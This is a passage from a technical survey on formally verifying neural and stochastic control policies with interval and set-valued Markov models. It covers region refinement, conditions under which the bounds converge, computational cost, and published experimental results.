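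Comparing the models at the same number of noise cells somewhat favours the set-valued one. On the 3D unicycle, the set-valued model with 37 noise cells took 11.9 minutes in total and left an average gap of 0.558, while an interval MDP with 101 cells took 13.3 minutes and left a smaller gap of 0.497. With 65 cells, the set-valued model had a smaller gap than the interval MDP, at 0.367, but took 16.6 minutes. Interval MDPs also have fast solvers in C++ and Julia, which this comparison did not use and which set-valued models still lacked.

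Multi-interval MDPs were much slower than either. For the four rooms, they took about two and a half hours and left a gap of 0.102. On the 3D unicycle, the solver exceeded its six-hour limit with both 65 and 101 noise cells.

None of these systems has a neural controller. Building a set-valued MDP for a system that does would require enclosing Reach(r, c) using bounds on the network. Loose bounds would make the reachable sets touch more regions and make both kinds of model less precise, so the improvement for a neural policy could be quite different.

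## Refining the regions, and whether the bounds converge

Refinement means splitting regions of the finite model to tighten its bounds. One has to decide which region to split and where to cut it.

The earlier example of region R shows what a split can achieve. The policy pushes, which causes a failure, with probability at most 0.3 in the left half of R and at most 0.6 in the right half. Holding returns the system to R. The two-step bound on the failure probability was 0.84 because the adversary could place the system in the right half both times.

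Now suppose that holding always leads to the left half. A model with R as a single region has no way to express this, so its bound stays at 0.84. If each half becomes a region of its own, the one-step bounds are 0.3 and 0.6, and the two-step bounds are

- 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.51 from the left half;
- 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.3 = 0.72 from the right half.

The bound for all of R falls from 0.84 to 0.72, although the intervals for the policy have not changed. If holding could lead to either half, the worst bound would still be 0.84 after the split.

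### Splitting the start regions

MOSAIC, the 2020 method of Bacci and Parker for faulty actuators, refines only the start regions. It needs a threshold for the acceptable failure probability and then proceeds as follows:

1. Build the finite model and solve it.
2. Split the start regions whose bound is not below the threshold.
3. Rebuild the part of the model that follows from the new, smaller regions, and solve that part again.
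4. Repeat until every start region meets the threshold or the pieces are smaller than a set size.

MOSAIC unfolds the model forward, so smaller start regions lead to smaller regions at each later step of the horizon. On a pendulum problem with a 7-step horizon, 50 refinement steps lowered the bound in many start regions and uncovered new areas where it is 0, while enlarging the model from about 160,000 to 225,000 states.

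MOSAIC does not compute a lower bound on the failure probability, so it cannot distinguish a dangerous region from one that is merely too coarse. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, the true failure probability is 0.3 everywhere in a square start region with sides of length 1, and the smallest permitted size is 0.01. The program will halve each side seven times and produce 16,384 pieces, none of which can meet the threshold. A lower bound above 0.1 would have shown at the start that splitting was pointless.

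### Splitting where the policy varies

Bacci and Parker's 2022 method for stochastic policies refines each region while it builds the model, before anyone knows whether the region matters. It splits a region into parts until the probability spread in each part is below a chosen value, such as 0.1 or 0.33. Each part then becomes one choice in the interval MDP.

Computing the spread takes several mixed-integer programs for every part, so the program first tries something faster:

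1. Pick 1,000 random states in the part and run the network on each of them.
2. If the sampled probabilities of some action already differ by more than the chosen value, split the part.
3. Otherwise, compute valid bounds with mixed-integer programs, and split the part only if these are too far apart.

The sampled spread never exceeds the true spread, since the network may take more extreme values between the samples. If the sampled spread is already too large, the part needs splitting, and the algorithm can skip the mixed-integer programs.

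To choose the cut, the program takes the action whose sampled probabilities have the widest spread and sorts the sampled states along each direction of the template. For every possible cut, it labels the states before the cut 1 and those after it 0. It then scores the cut by cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the states labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) over those labelled 0, where p is the probability of the action in each state. The score is low if the action is likely before the cut and unlikely after it. The program uses the cut and direction with the lowest score.

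For example, suppose the policy brakes at four states, in order, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. A cut after the first state scores 0.57, a cut after the second 0.23, and a cut after the third 0.44. The program cuts after the second state, where the score is lowest, and so separates the states where the policy usually brakes from those where it usually doesn't.

The score works less well when all the probabilities are on the same side of 0.5. Suppose the probability of braking falls from 0.95 to 0.55 across a region. The spread is 0.4, so the region may need splitting, but label 1 gives a lower score than label 0 for every state, so the best cut is as close to the far edge as possible. Bacci and Parker noticed that skewed samples can lead to poor cuts, and they weight the samples by how common their probabilities are. In their printed formula, however, a weight does not change which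 label is better for a state, so it would not help here. They also set a minimum size for each piece, which at least prevents extremely thin slices.

A poor cut cannot make the bound unsound, because the soundness proof holds for any set of parts that covers the region. The location of a cut affects only the size of the model and the tightness of the bound. The intervals come from the mixed-integer programs. Using the lowest and highest sampled probabilities instead could make the bound unsound, because an unsampled state could have a probability outside that range.

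A more serious weakness is that the method splits regions according to how much the policy varies, without considering safety. It may split a region many times although every action there is harmless. It may also leave a large region whole because the policy hardly varies within it, even if the next states are widely spread. Bacci and Parker saw this second problem on the bouncing ball. Even with a permitted spread of 0.1, some boxes were so large that they contained most of the other states the system visited, and they eventually overlapped the unsafe set. With containment checks the bound was 0.63, whereas the analysis with octagons proved that the policy was safe.

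### Splitting where the bounds disagree

If the model provides both an upper and a lower bound, one can split the regions that contribute most to the gap between them. Adams and colleagues do this for neural models of the dynamics. They give each region r the score

(upper(r) − lower(r)) · Σ [U(r′, a, r) − L(r′, a, r)],

where upper(r) and lower(r) are the bounds on the probability of success from r, and the sum runs over all regions r′ and actions a. (The printed formula has the two bounds the wrong way round, which would make the scores negative.) The score is high if the outcome from r is uncertain and the adversary has a lot of freedom to send the system there. In each round, the program splits a fixed number of regions with the highest scores.

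The program uses the linear bounds on the network to choose which edge of a box to cut across. The bounds map each edge to a new line segment, and the program cuts across the edge they stretch the most. If they triple the length of one edge and halve the length of the other, cutting the first edge in half reduces the set of possible next means much more than cutting the second.

In an experiment with a car overtaking an obstacle, the program split the regions near the obstacle's corners and left others coarse. The final model had roughly a fifth as many regions as a uniform grid at the model's finest resolution.

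The score does not account for how likely the system is to visit r. It counts the intervals on all transitions into r equally, including those from regions the system almost never enters. These intervals are wide because of the range of means in each region that leads to r, and splitting r does not narrow that range.

Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems*, follow whole paths instead. They look for the states from which a system meets a requirement with at least, or less than, a given probability. A region is undecided if this threshold lies between its lower and upper bounds. For a threshold of 0.5, a region with bounds of 0.05 and 0.40 is therefore decided, while one with the much tighter bounds of 0.49 and 0.51 is not.

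Solving the interval model produces a best-case and a worst-case Markov chain, in which the adversary has fixed all the probabilities. From each undecided region, the program follows the possible paths through the best-case chain. Whenever a path reaches a region, it adds

(probability of the path so far) · (best-case − worst-case probability of success from that region)

to the region's score. It stops following a path once the outcome is certain or the path has become too unlikely. Suppose a path reaches region A with probability 0.5 and another reaches region B with probability 0.01. If the gap is 0.2 in A and 0.9 in B, they add 0.1 to the score of A and only 0.009 to that of B.

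For requirements about infinite runs, a path may enter a group of regions that the system can leave only if some transition has positive probability. If the lower bound on that transition is 0, the adversary decides whether the system can leave. The program then gives the score to the regions with such transitions, because splitting them may show whether the system can leave.

Dutreix and Coogan tested this on a nonlinear system with two state variables and truncated Gaussian noise. One requirement was that the system should stay in a marked area for at least two more steps after entering it, with probability at least 0.8. They split every region whose score was more than 10% of the highest and stopped when less than 13% of the state space was undecided. This took 12 rounds and just under two hours, and produced 3,531 regions. Their earlier method, which split all undecided regions, left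 21% undecided after 11 rounds and almost three hours.

A second requirement for the same system led to a very different division of the states, so anyone checking many requirements would have to repeat the refinement for each one. The system had no neural controller, but the score depends only on the finite model. The same calculation would therefore work for a neural policy if one also computed lower bounds.

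### A split can make the bound worse

Splitting a region of an interval MDP can loosen the bounds. Dutreix and Coogan point out that the upper limits of the two new regions can add up to more than the upper limit of the region they replace.

In the earlier Gaussian example, the mean lay in [0.2, 0.6], the standard deviation was 0.5, and the probability of landing in [0, 1] was at most 0.683. Splitting this target at 0.5 gives an upper bound of 0.383 for the left half, reached at a mean of 0.25, and 0.367 for the right half, reached at a mean of 0.6. No state has both means, but the adversary can use both bounds at once and assign the two halves a total probability of 0.750. If failure were certain from everywhere in [0, 1], the split would raise the one-step bound from 0.683 to 0.750.

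Adams and colleagues state without proof that the error decreases monotonically as the regions shrink. The example shows that this is not true of every split, though the bounds may still improve over many splits.

*Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) describes a similar effect in systems where random timers determine which event happens next. In its example, the first timer's duration is uniform between 3 and 4 seconds, and the second's is uniform between 0 and 4. The first timer runs out before the second with probability 1/8. The finite model divides the possible times into intervals and lets the adversary decide the order whenever two intervals overlap. If the second timer has the intervals [0, 2] and [2, 4], the upper bound on this probability is 1/2. With the intervals [0, 1], [1, 3] and [3, 4], it rises to 3/4, because [1,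 3] and [3, 4] both touch the first timer's range. The paper conjectures that the error still tends to zero as the intervals shrink. It also suggests that the bounds might never get worse if each refinement kept the old interval borders and only added new ones.

For set-valued MDPs, which assign exact probabilities to sets of next regions, splitting regions and noise cells never raises the upper bound if all the old borders are kept. Keeping them was not enough in the Gaussian example, where the split only added a border at 0.5. In a set-valued MDP, the reachable set of a smaller region and a smaller noise cell lies inside the old reachable set, so every new region it touches is part of an old region that the old set touched. If the new values are no higher than the old ones with j − 1 steps left, the adversary cannot find a worse next region with j steps left. Repeating this argument for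 each step proves the claim for the whole horizon.

### When finer regions close the gap

Gracia and Lahijanian (2026) ask under what condition the upper and lower bounds both converge to the true probability as all the regions shrink. The answer depends on how far apart the distributions in an ambiguity set are. They measure this with the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each amount of probability moved by the distance it moves. Moving 0.4 of the probability to a region 0.01 away adds only 0.004 to the Wasserstein distance, whereas the total variation distance used earlier would be 0.4.

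The ambiguity diameter of a finite model is the largest Wasserstein distance between any two distributions in the same ambiguity set. A way of building models has vanishing ambiguity if this diameter tends to zero as the regions and noise cells shrink. Gracia and Lahijanian prove that both bounds then converge to the true probability, for every finite horizon and every requirement in a version of LTL for finite runs. The theorem assumes that

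- the safe set and the set of possible noise values are bounded;
- the next state has a probability density with a finite maximum;
- the next state changes by at most a constant L times any change in the state or the noise;
- the regions follow the borders of the labelled areas, which have zero volume.

The probability of success jumps at the border of the goal or the unsafe set, so moving a little probability across such a border can change the outcome completely. However, the density is bounded, so the system rarely lands in a thin strip around the border. Everywhere else the probability of success changes continuously, and moving probability over a short distance has little effect. The error in one step therefore tends to zero, as does the sum of the errors over a finite number of steps.

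A program that keeps refining will therefore reach any desired precision in finite time, as long as every region eventually shrinks. The cuts may depend on earlier results, but a strategy that leaves some regions coarse forever does not meet this condition.

The ambiguity of a set-valued MDP vanishes as its regions and noise cells shrink. The adversary can only divide each noise cell's probability among the regions that the cell's reachable set touches, so turning one allowed distribution into another only requires moving that probability among those regions. If every region and noise cell is at most 2η across, each reachable set is at most 4Lη across. The distance between the points that represent the regions can add another 2η, so the ambiguity diameter is at most (4L + 2)η.

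A simple system shows why the choice of distance between distributions matters. Let x′ = 2x + w, where w is uniform between −1 and 1, with the states divided into regions and the noise into cells, all of width 0.1. From the region between 0 and 0.1, the next states for each noise cell cover a range of width 0.3, which is exactly three regions. The adversary can put all of the probability on every third region, or all of it on the regions immediately to their right. The total variation distance between these two distributions is 1 however fine the grid is. But no probability has to move more than two region widths to turn one into the other, so the Wasserstein distance tends to zero as the grid is refined.

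### Intervals that stay at 0 and 1

The same system shows how an interval MDP can fail to converge. If the goal is all states from 0 upward and the horizon is one step, the true probability of success from the region between 0 and 0.1 is between 0.5 and 0.6.

No reachable set fits inside a single region, so every lower limit is 0. Most next regions touch the reachable sets of three noise cells. Each cell has probability 0.05, which gives these regions an upper limit of 0.15. The upper limits add up to 1.65 for the regions in the goal and to 1.35 for those outside it. Since both sums exceed 1, the adversary can put all the probability inside the goal or all of it outside.

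| Width of regions and noise cells | True probability | Set-valued MDP | Interval MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 to 0.51 | 0.5 to 0.51 | 0 to 1 |

Refining the grid lowers each upper bound on a transition probability, but the number of regions grows at the same rate, and each noise cell still counts three times in the sum of the upper bounds. Refining only the noise cells does not help either, because the source region spreads to twice its width even under a single noise value.

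Gracia and Lahijanian use a counterexample of this kind to prove that the bounds from interval MDPs built from reachable sets need not converge. Half of the noise leads into the goal, but every reachable set touches at least two regions, so the lower and upper bounds stay at 0 and 1 for every sufficiently fine uniform grid. Treating the goal as one large region, as is often done in practice, would fix the one-step calculation here. They explain that the problem then reappears over longer horizons, where the states from which the system can reach the goal take the place of the goal.

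The set-valued model and the interval MDP were both tested on two systems. In the first, a controller has to bring a temperature to between 20.75 and 21.25 within 20 steps without leaving the range from 19 to 22. After eight rounds of refinement, with 1,280 regions and 256 noise cells, the gap between the set-valued model's bounds was within 2%. The gap for the interval MDP did not shrink with refinement.

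The second system is a cart that has to reach a charging station within 60 steps while avoiding obstacles. If it drives through water, it must dry off on a carpet before it charges. Refinement again improved the set-valued bounds, while the interval bounds remained close to 0 and 1 over much of the state space. Neither system has a neural controller.

The negative result is stated as a theorem about every system that spreads some set of states further apart in one step, but the proof constructs a particular example. It therefore shows that this way of computing intervals can fail, but not how often it does. Gracia and Lahijanian say that other ways of building interval MDPs may behave differently. The theorem also covers only uniform grids, although they expect the same problem on other grids because reachable sets would still straddle cell borders. They also do not show that the ambiguity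 must vanish for the bounds to converge, so the bounds might converge for some requirements even if it does not.

Intervals converge if the noise is additive and Gaussian and one computes them with the exact formula. In the example, the next mean varies by 0.2 across a source region of width 0.1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5 instead of uniform noise, the widths of all the transition intervals add up to about 0.32. For regions of width 0.01, the sum is about 0.032. With reachable sets and uniform noise, it was 3 for both region widths.

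The sum of the interval widths limits how much two allowed distributions can differ. If this sum tends to zero, so does their total variation distance, and the gap over a fixed number of steps disappears. Narrowing each interval is not enough, because the number of intervals grows as the regions shrink. Dutreix and Coogan argue that their bounds converge because the transition errors tend to zero. That alone would not rule out the problem with reachable sets, but their intervals avoid it because they use the density of additive noise, as the Gaussian formula does.

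### Convergence for neural policies

The convergence theorem for set-valued MDPs covers a ReLU policy that outputs a continuous action, if the environment meets the other conditions. Such a network has a Lipschitz constant, so the closed-loop system has one too. But the constant can be large. It was 11 in the earlier example with a steep policy, which makes the bound on the ambiguity diameter 46η. In a two-dimensional state space, guaranteeing a diameter of 0.01 this way would take more than ten million square regions per unit of area. The theorem also gives no convergence rate for the bounds on failure.

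A deterministic policy that switches between discrete actions does not meet the conditions, because the next state jumps where the policy changes action. A random policy in a deterministic environment also fails them, because each state has only a few possible successors, so the next state has no probability density.

For random policies, convergence can be argued more directly. Assume that the environment is continuous, the unsafe set includes its own border, and all regions shrink to single points over the whole horizon. A softmax policy is continuous, so the intervals for the action probabilities shrink to the true values. Each next region also shrinks to the true next state. A region can keep touching the unsafe set only if the point it shrinks to is unsafe. Working backward from the last step then shows that the upper bound on the failure probability from every start state converges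 to the true value.

In Bacci and Parker's method, lowering the permitted probability spread does not by itself make the bound converge. If each action's probability is constant throughout a region, the spread there is already 0, so the region stays the same size. Containment checks can also prevent convergence, because they replace a small region with a larger one. Guaranteeing convergence would require limiting the size of the regions as well as the spread, and turning off the containment checks.

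## What has been verified, and at what cost

Researchers have applied these methods to only a handful of trained policies. Vinzent and colleagues call research on neural policies with probabilistic behaviour "scarce", and their 2026 overview lists just two works on random policies. Most test problems are standard control exercises with two to four state variables. The aircraft study by Katz and colleagues was larger, but took about ten days on nine processor cores.

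### Faulty actuators

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two problems from OpenAI Gym, a collection of environments for reinforcement learning. In the pendulum problem, the policy pushes a pole left or right to keep it upright, and the state consists of the pole's angle and angular velocity. In the cartpole problem, the pole stands on a cart that the policy moves left or right, so the state also includes the cart's position and speed. In both, the policy fails if the pole tilts too far to recover.

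Each policy was trained for 6,000 runs of up to 1,000 steps, with the faults switched on so the network could learn to allow for them. Each network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Every action executes twice with probability 0.2, and the horizon is 7 steps. The computer had four cores and 64 GB of memory.

| Problem | State variables | States in the finite model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | About 160,000, then 225,000 after refinement | About 50 minutes |
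| Cartpole | 4 | Up to about 75,000 | About 30 minutes |

The results are maps of bounds over the start states rather than a single number. For the pendulum, the bound is exactly 0 on part of the start set. For cartpole, it is close to 0 over large parts of the start set.

Cartpole has twice as many variables but produced the smaller model. This is possible because MOSAIC unfolds the model forward and creates only the regions the system might reach. The model's size therefore depends on how far the next states spread and how often the policy changes its action within a region.

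The horizon is very short compared with the training runs. In standard cartpole, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 7 steps cover 0.14 seconds of balancing, or 0.28 seconds if every action sticks.

### Random policies

For their 2022 method, Bacci and Parker trained stochastic policies with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. The policies had to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps, keep a safe distance in the cruise control problem for 7 steps, and balance a pendulum for 6 steps. Each run had a three-hour limit. Building the model took much longer than solving it.

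On the ball, the shape of the regions decided the result, as described earlier (0.63 for boxes and 0 for octagons, both for the larger set of start states). In the cruise control problem, the containment checks made more difference than the shape. These are the bounds for a permitted probability spread of 0.33:

| Shape of the regions | With containment checks | Without containment checks |
|---|---|---|
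| Boxes | 0.084 | 0.040 |
| Octagons | 0.078 | 0.031 |

Turning off the checks more than halved the bound for both boxes and octagons. Octagons gave a tighter bound than boxes, 7% lower with the checks and 22% lower without them. With boxes, turning off the checks lengthened the run from 85 to 176 minutes, just inside the three-hour limit.

Templates with other directions gave worse bounds than octagons when combined with the checks, so a more flexible shape is not always better. Choosing a template may take trial and error.

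### Training a policy so that it is easier to verify

In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid the network analysis by changing the training. They divide the continuous states into finitely many "decision units" and train the network on these units instead of on exact states, so the policy's output is the same for every state in a unit.

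Suppose one unit contains all gaps from 5 to 5.5 metres at a given speed. The network brakes with the same probability, say 0.75, at every gap in that range, so running it once gives the exact probability. This requires no bounds on logits, no mixed-integer programs and no access to the weights. Because the probability does not vary within a unit, the finite model can be an ordinary MDP. A region that overlaps three units needs three choices, one for each part.

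Yang and colleagues also use the units to recognize when they can reuse an existing region, which slows the growth of the model. They compute two kinds of upper bound on the failure probability and report tighter bounds over longer horizons, with less effort, than the previous state of the art.

This approach is promising for someone who has yet to train a policy, but it does not verify an existing network that takes exact states as input. One could round each state to the middle of its unit before passing it to such a network, but the guarantee would apply only to the rounded policy, which may behave differently from the original.

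The training also complicates comparisons with other methods. Unless both methods analyze the same network, a lower failure bound may come from a safer policy rather than a more precise analysis. Large units make control coarser because the policy cannot react to changes within a unit, but small units increase the number of regions.

### Verification without a time limit

Vinzent and colleagues' 2026 method applies to deterministic ReLU policies whose actions have random outcomes. It doesn't limit the number of steps, but all state variables must be integers within a fixed range.

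The user sets a threshold for the failure probability, and the program starts with a very coarse finite model that only separates unsafe states from the rest. If the failure bound of this model is at most the threshold, the policy is safe. Otherwise, the adversary in the model has a strategy that exceeds the threshold, and the program checks whether the real system could do the same:

1. Collect the paths that lead to unsafe states under this strategy, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds the threshold.
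2. Check whether the real system can follow each path, and whether the policy would actually choose the actions along it.
3. Check whether a single start state can produce enough of these paths.
4. If a check fails, add a condition that splits the regions responsible, and repeat the analysis with the new regions.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the finite model contains two paths to failure, each with probability 0.3. Their combined probability of 0.6 exceeds the threshold. But if one path is possible only from x = 1 and the other only from x = 2, no start state fails with probability above 0.3 along these paths. The program then adds a condition that separates the two start states.

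If all the checks succeed, the failure probability exceeds the threshold. Running the program with several thresholds therefore gives both lower and upper bounds, whereas Bacci and Parker's methods give only upper bounds.

Vinzent and colleagues obtained non-trivial bounds in experiments on probabilistic versions of their earlier test problems. Adding random outcomes only slightly increased the computation needed to build the finite model. They also translated the policies directly into the input languages of standard probabilistic model checkers, but the checkers could solve almost none of the problems.

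### What drives the cost

On a fixed grid, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Take 20 cells for each variable. The table also shows the memory for a model with one choice per region that stores an interval for every pair of regions, at 16 bytes per interval:

| State variables | Regions | Memory for all intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 2.6 MB |
| 4 | 160,000 | 410 GB |
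| 6 | 64 million | 66,000 TB |

Halving the cell width multiplies the number of regions by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. It multiplies the number of intervals by 16 and 4,096, respectively.

The memory column applies to continuous noise. For a random policy with two actions in a deterministic environment, an abstraction with 160,000 regions and one choice per region needs only about 5 MB.

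The three experiments by Adams and colleagues that use neural models of the dynamics show how far refinement can reduce the number of regions. A uniform grid with as many regions as the final model would have only about 39 cells per variable in two dimensions, 22 in three and 7 in five.

These models still gave useful guarantees. In the three-dimensional problem, where a car overtakes an obstacle, Adams and colleagues sorted the start states into those whose probability of success is certainly at least 0.95, those whose probability is certainly below 0.95, and those left undecided. Refinement settled many of the undecided states. In the two-dimensional problem, where the controller had to visit two destinations while avoiding obstacles, the bounds resembled those of an earlier study with less noisy data. In five dimensions, they showed that from each state in a large part of the state space,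 the system either almost always or almost never succeeds. This last experiment took 2 hours, including 1.5 hours to build the models.

Doubling the number of steps on a fixed grid doubles the rounds of value iteration but leaves the model unchanged, whereas forward unfolding makes the model grow with each step. In the cruise control problem with octagons and no containment checks, 7 steps produced 16,899 regions. If the growth was even and began with a single region, each step multiplied the number of new regions by about 3.9, and 10 steps would produce almost a million regions. With the checks, 7 steps produced 6,394 regions. On the same assumptions, that is a factor of about 3.3, and 10 steps would produce roughly 230,000.

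Network size matters mainly in the step that bounds the network's output. A larger network takes longer to analyze in each region. It can also increase the number of regions, because looser bounds or a more steeply varying policy require more splitting.

### Storing the intervals axis by axis

Mathiesen and colleagues save memory with the model described earlier, which they call an orthogonally decoupled interval MDP. It stores separate intervals for each axis, so a region on a grid with m cells for each of n variables needs about n · m intervals instead of mⁿ. With 20 cells per variable, memory falls from 410 GB to about 0.2 GB in four dimensions, and from 66,000 TB to about 120 GB in six.

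The structure also makes the bounds tighter. Suppose a system moves on a two-by-two grid of boxes. The probability of landing on the left and the probability of landing at the bottom both lie in [0.4, 0.6], and the two are independent. Failure is certain from the bottom left and top right boxes and impossible from the other two.

An ordinary interval MDP that multiplies the bounds gives each box the interval [0.16, 0.36]. The adversary can assign 0.16 to each harmless box and the remaining 0.68 to the dangerous ones. But if p is the true probability of landing on the left and q that of landing at the bottom, the failure probability is

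p · q + (1 − p) · (1 − q),

which is at most 0.52. It reaches this value when p and q are both 0.6 or both 0.4.

Maximizing such products exactly is difficult on a large grid, so Mathiesen and colleagues compute an upper bound one axis at a time:

1. Assume that the system lands on the left. The worst allowed probability of landing at the bottom is then 0.6, which gives a failure probability of 0.6.
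2. Assume that it lands on the right. The worst allowed probability of landing at the top is also 0.6, so the failure probability is again 0.6.
3. Find the worst probabilities for left and right, using these two results as their values. Since both values are 0.6, the bound is 0.6.

The bound is above 0.52 because the adversary may use a different distribution on the vertical axis for each side, while the real system has only one. It is still below 0.68. Mathiesen and colleagues prove that this procedure never gives a looser bound than an ordinary interval MDP built by multiplying the same intervals.

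They compared the new structure with the method of Adams and colleagues on the same grids, using 12 processor cores and 200 GB of memory. The last column shows the guaranteed probability of success or safety, averaged over the regions:

| Problem | Method | Memory | Total time | Average guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building temperature, 4 variables | Axis by axis | 3 MB | 0.3 seconds | 0.263 |
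| | Adams and colleagues | 105 MB | 8 seconds | 0.090 |
| Car with a learned model, 3 variables | Axis by axis | 352 MB | 33 seconds | 0.362 |
| | Adams and colleagues | 14,266 MB | 6 minutes | 0.216 |
| Cartpole with a neural model, 4 variables | Axis by axis | 611 MB | 13 minutes | 0.004 |
| | Adams and colleagues | 1,591 MB | 11.8 hours | 0.000 |
| Linear system, 6 variables | Axis by axis | 237 MB | 6 minutes | 0.958 |
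| | Adams and colleagues | Out of memory | – | – |
| Linear system, 7 variables | Axis by axis | 2,311 MB | 3.9 hours | 0.952 |
| | Adams and colleagues | – | Over 24 hours | – |

The six- and seven-dimensional results are impressive, since storing all pairs of regions would have taken about 1.1 TB and 70 TB. They were possible because eight cells per variable were enough for these two systems, which are linear and have no controller to design. A system with a narrow safe passage would need a finer grid.

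The solver still has to consider every possible next region for each region, so going from six to seven variables multiplied the solving time by 39.

Cartpole is the only problem in the comparison in which a neural network describes the dynamics. The new method took far less time there than the ordinary interval MDP, entirely because building the model was faster. Solving the model took longer (551 seconds instead of 4). The average guarantee of 0.4% is of no practical use, and the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was slightly wider than with the ordinary interval MDP.

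In two dimensions, an older kind of model can use memory more efficiently. On a car parking problem, SySCoRe, a program based on ordinary MDPs and separate error bounds, reached an average error of 0.006 with 115 MB, while the axis-by-axis model needed 938 MB for an error of 0.007. But SySCoRe used 600 cells per variable and the axis-by-axis model used 150. With the same number of cells per variable, a four-dimensional problem would need 130 billion regions in SySCoRe and 500 million in the axis-by-axis model. Mathiesen and colleagues therefore expect their axis-by-axis model to scale better to higher dimensions.

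The method requires noise that is independent across the axes. A gust of wind that pushes a vehicle forward and to the left at the same time violates this condition. A deterministic policy may still base its action on all the state variables together, because its action in any given state is fixed and only the noise is random.

A random policy does create dependence, because the choice between braking and accelerating affects both the position and the speed. An extension of the method, which allows the next state to follow a mixture of Gaussians with weights that depend on the current state, could handle this. Each action would have its own Gaussian, weighted by the probability of that action. The intervals for the weights would come from the same network analysis that Bacci and Parker use. None of the ten test problems has a random neural policy, so this combination is untested.

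The method also assumes a regular grid, so it can't yet be combined with refinement that splits only selected regions. Such refinement kept the models of Adams and colleagues small.

### Does the size of the network matter?

In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), Gross and Spieker objected that Bacci and Parker's methods "do not scale well" to policies with many layers and neurons. Their alternative runs the network without analyzing its weights. It begins at the start state, computes the probability of each action there, and adds every state that can follow. It repeats this for the new states until no more appear. The result is an ordinary Markov chain, which the model checker Storm solves.

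This works for a network of any size, but only if the states and actions are discrete. Gross and Spieker tested it on three simple games:

| Game | Neurons per hidden layer (two layers) | States | Transitions | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 64 | 496 | 2,000 | 11 seconds | Crosses the road with probability 0.7 |
| Avoidance | 64 | 15,625 | 892,165 | 22 minutes | Collides within 100 steps with probability 0.84 |
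| Crazy Climber | 1,024 | 40,960 | 270,336 | 22 minutes | Eventually collides with probability 1 |

They also analyzed each policy as if it always took its most likely action. For Crazy Climber, this simplification gave a collision probability of 0 instead of 1. The most likely action apparently avoids every obstacle, but with no time limit, even a small chance of a wrong move in each round can make a collision certain. Ignoring a policy's randomness can therefore make the analysis badly wrong.

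The objection is plausible for the mixed-integer programs that Bacci and Parker use, because these programs take exponential time to solve in the worst case. The policies in Bacci and Parker's experiments have at most 192 hidden neurons, whereas the Crazy Climber network has 2,048. However, Gross and Spieker did not measure how the running time of these methods grows with the size of the network. They compared their own method only with other methods for discrete states.

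Their alternative is also no substitute when the states are continuous. They say its main limitation, even with discrete states, is the growing number of states and transitions.

A more direct approach is to replace the mixed-integer programs with faster bounds. Doubling the width of every hidden layer makes interval propagation only about four times slower, since most weights connect one hidden layer to the next. Linear bound propagation takes longer but also avoids exponential growth in running time. With such methods, Adams and colleagues could analyze networks with five hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

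The cartpole comparison also suggests that analyzing the network need not take up most of the computing time. Building the model took 42,326 seconds with Adams and colleagues' method and 236 seconds with Mathiesen and colleagues' method. Both times include bounding the same network in each region. If the two programs did this in a similar way, the network analysis took less than 1% of the longer time, and nearly all the rest went into computing transition probabilities.

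Fast bounds are looser, though, and they tend to get even looser as a network gets deeper. The program then has to split more regions, which can cancel the time saved in each one. How quickly this happens for large random policies has to be tested by experiment, and Bacci and Parker's experiments, which used networks of at most two layers of 64 neurons, are too small to show it.
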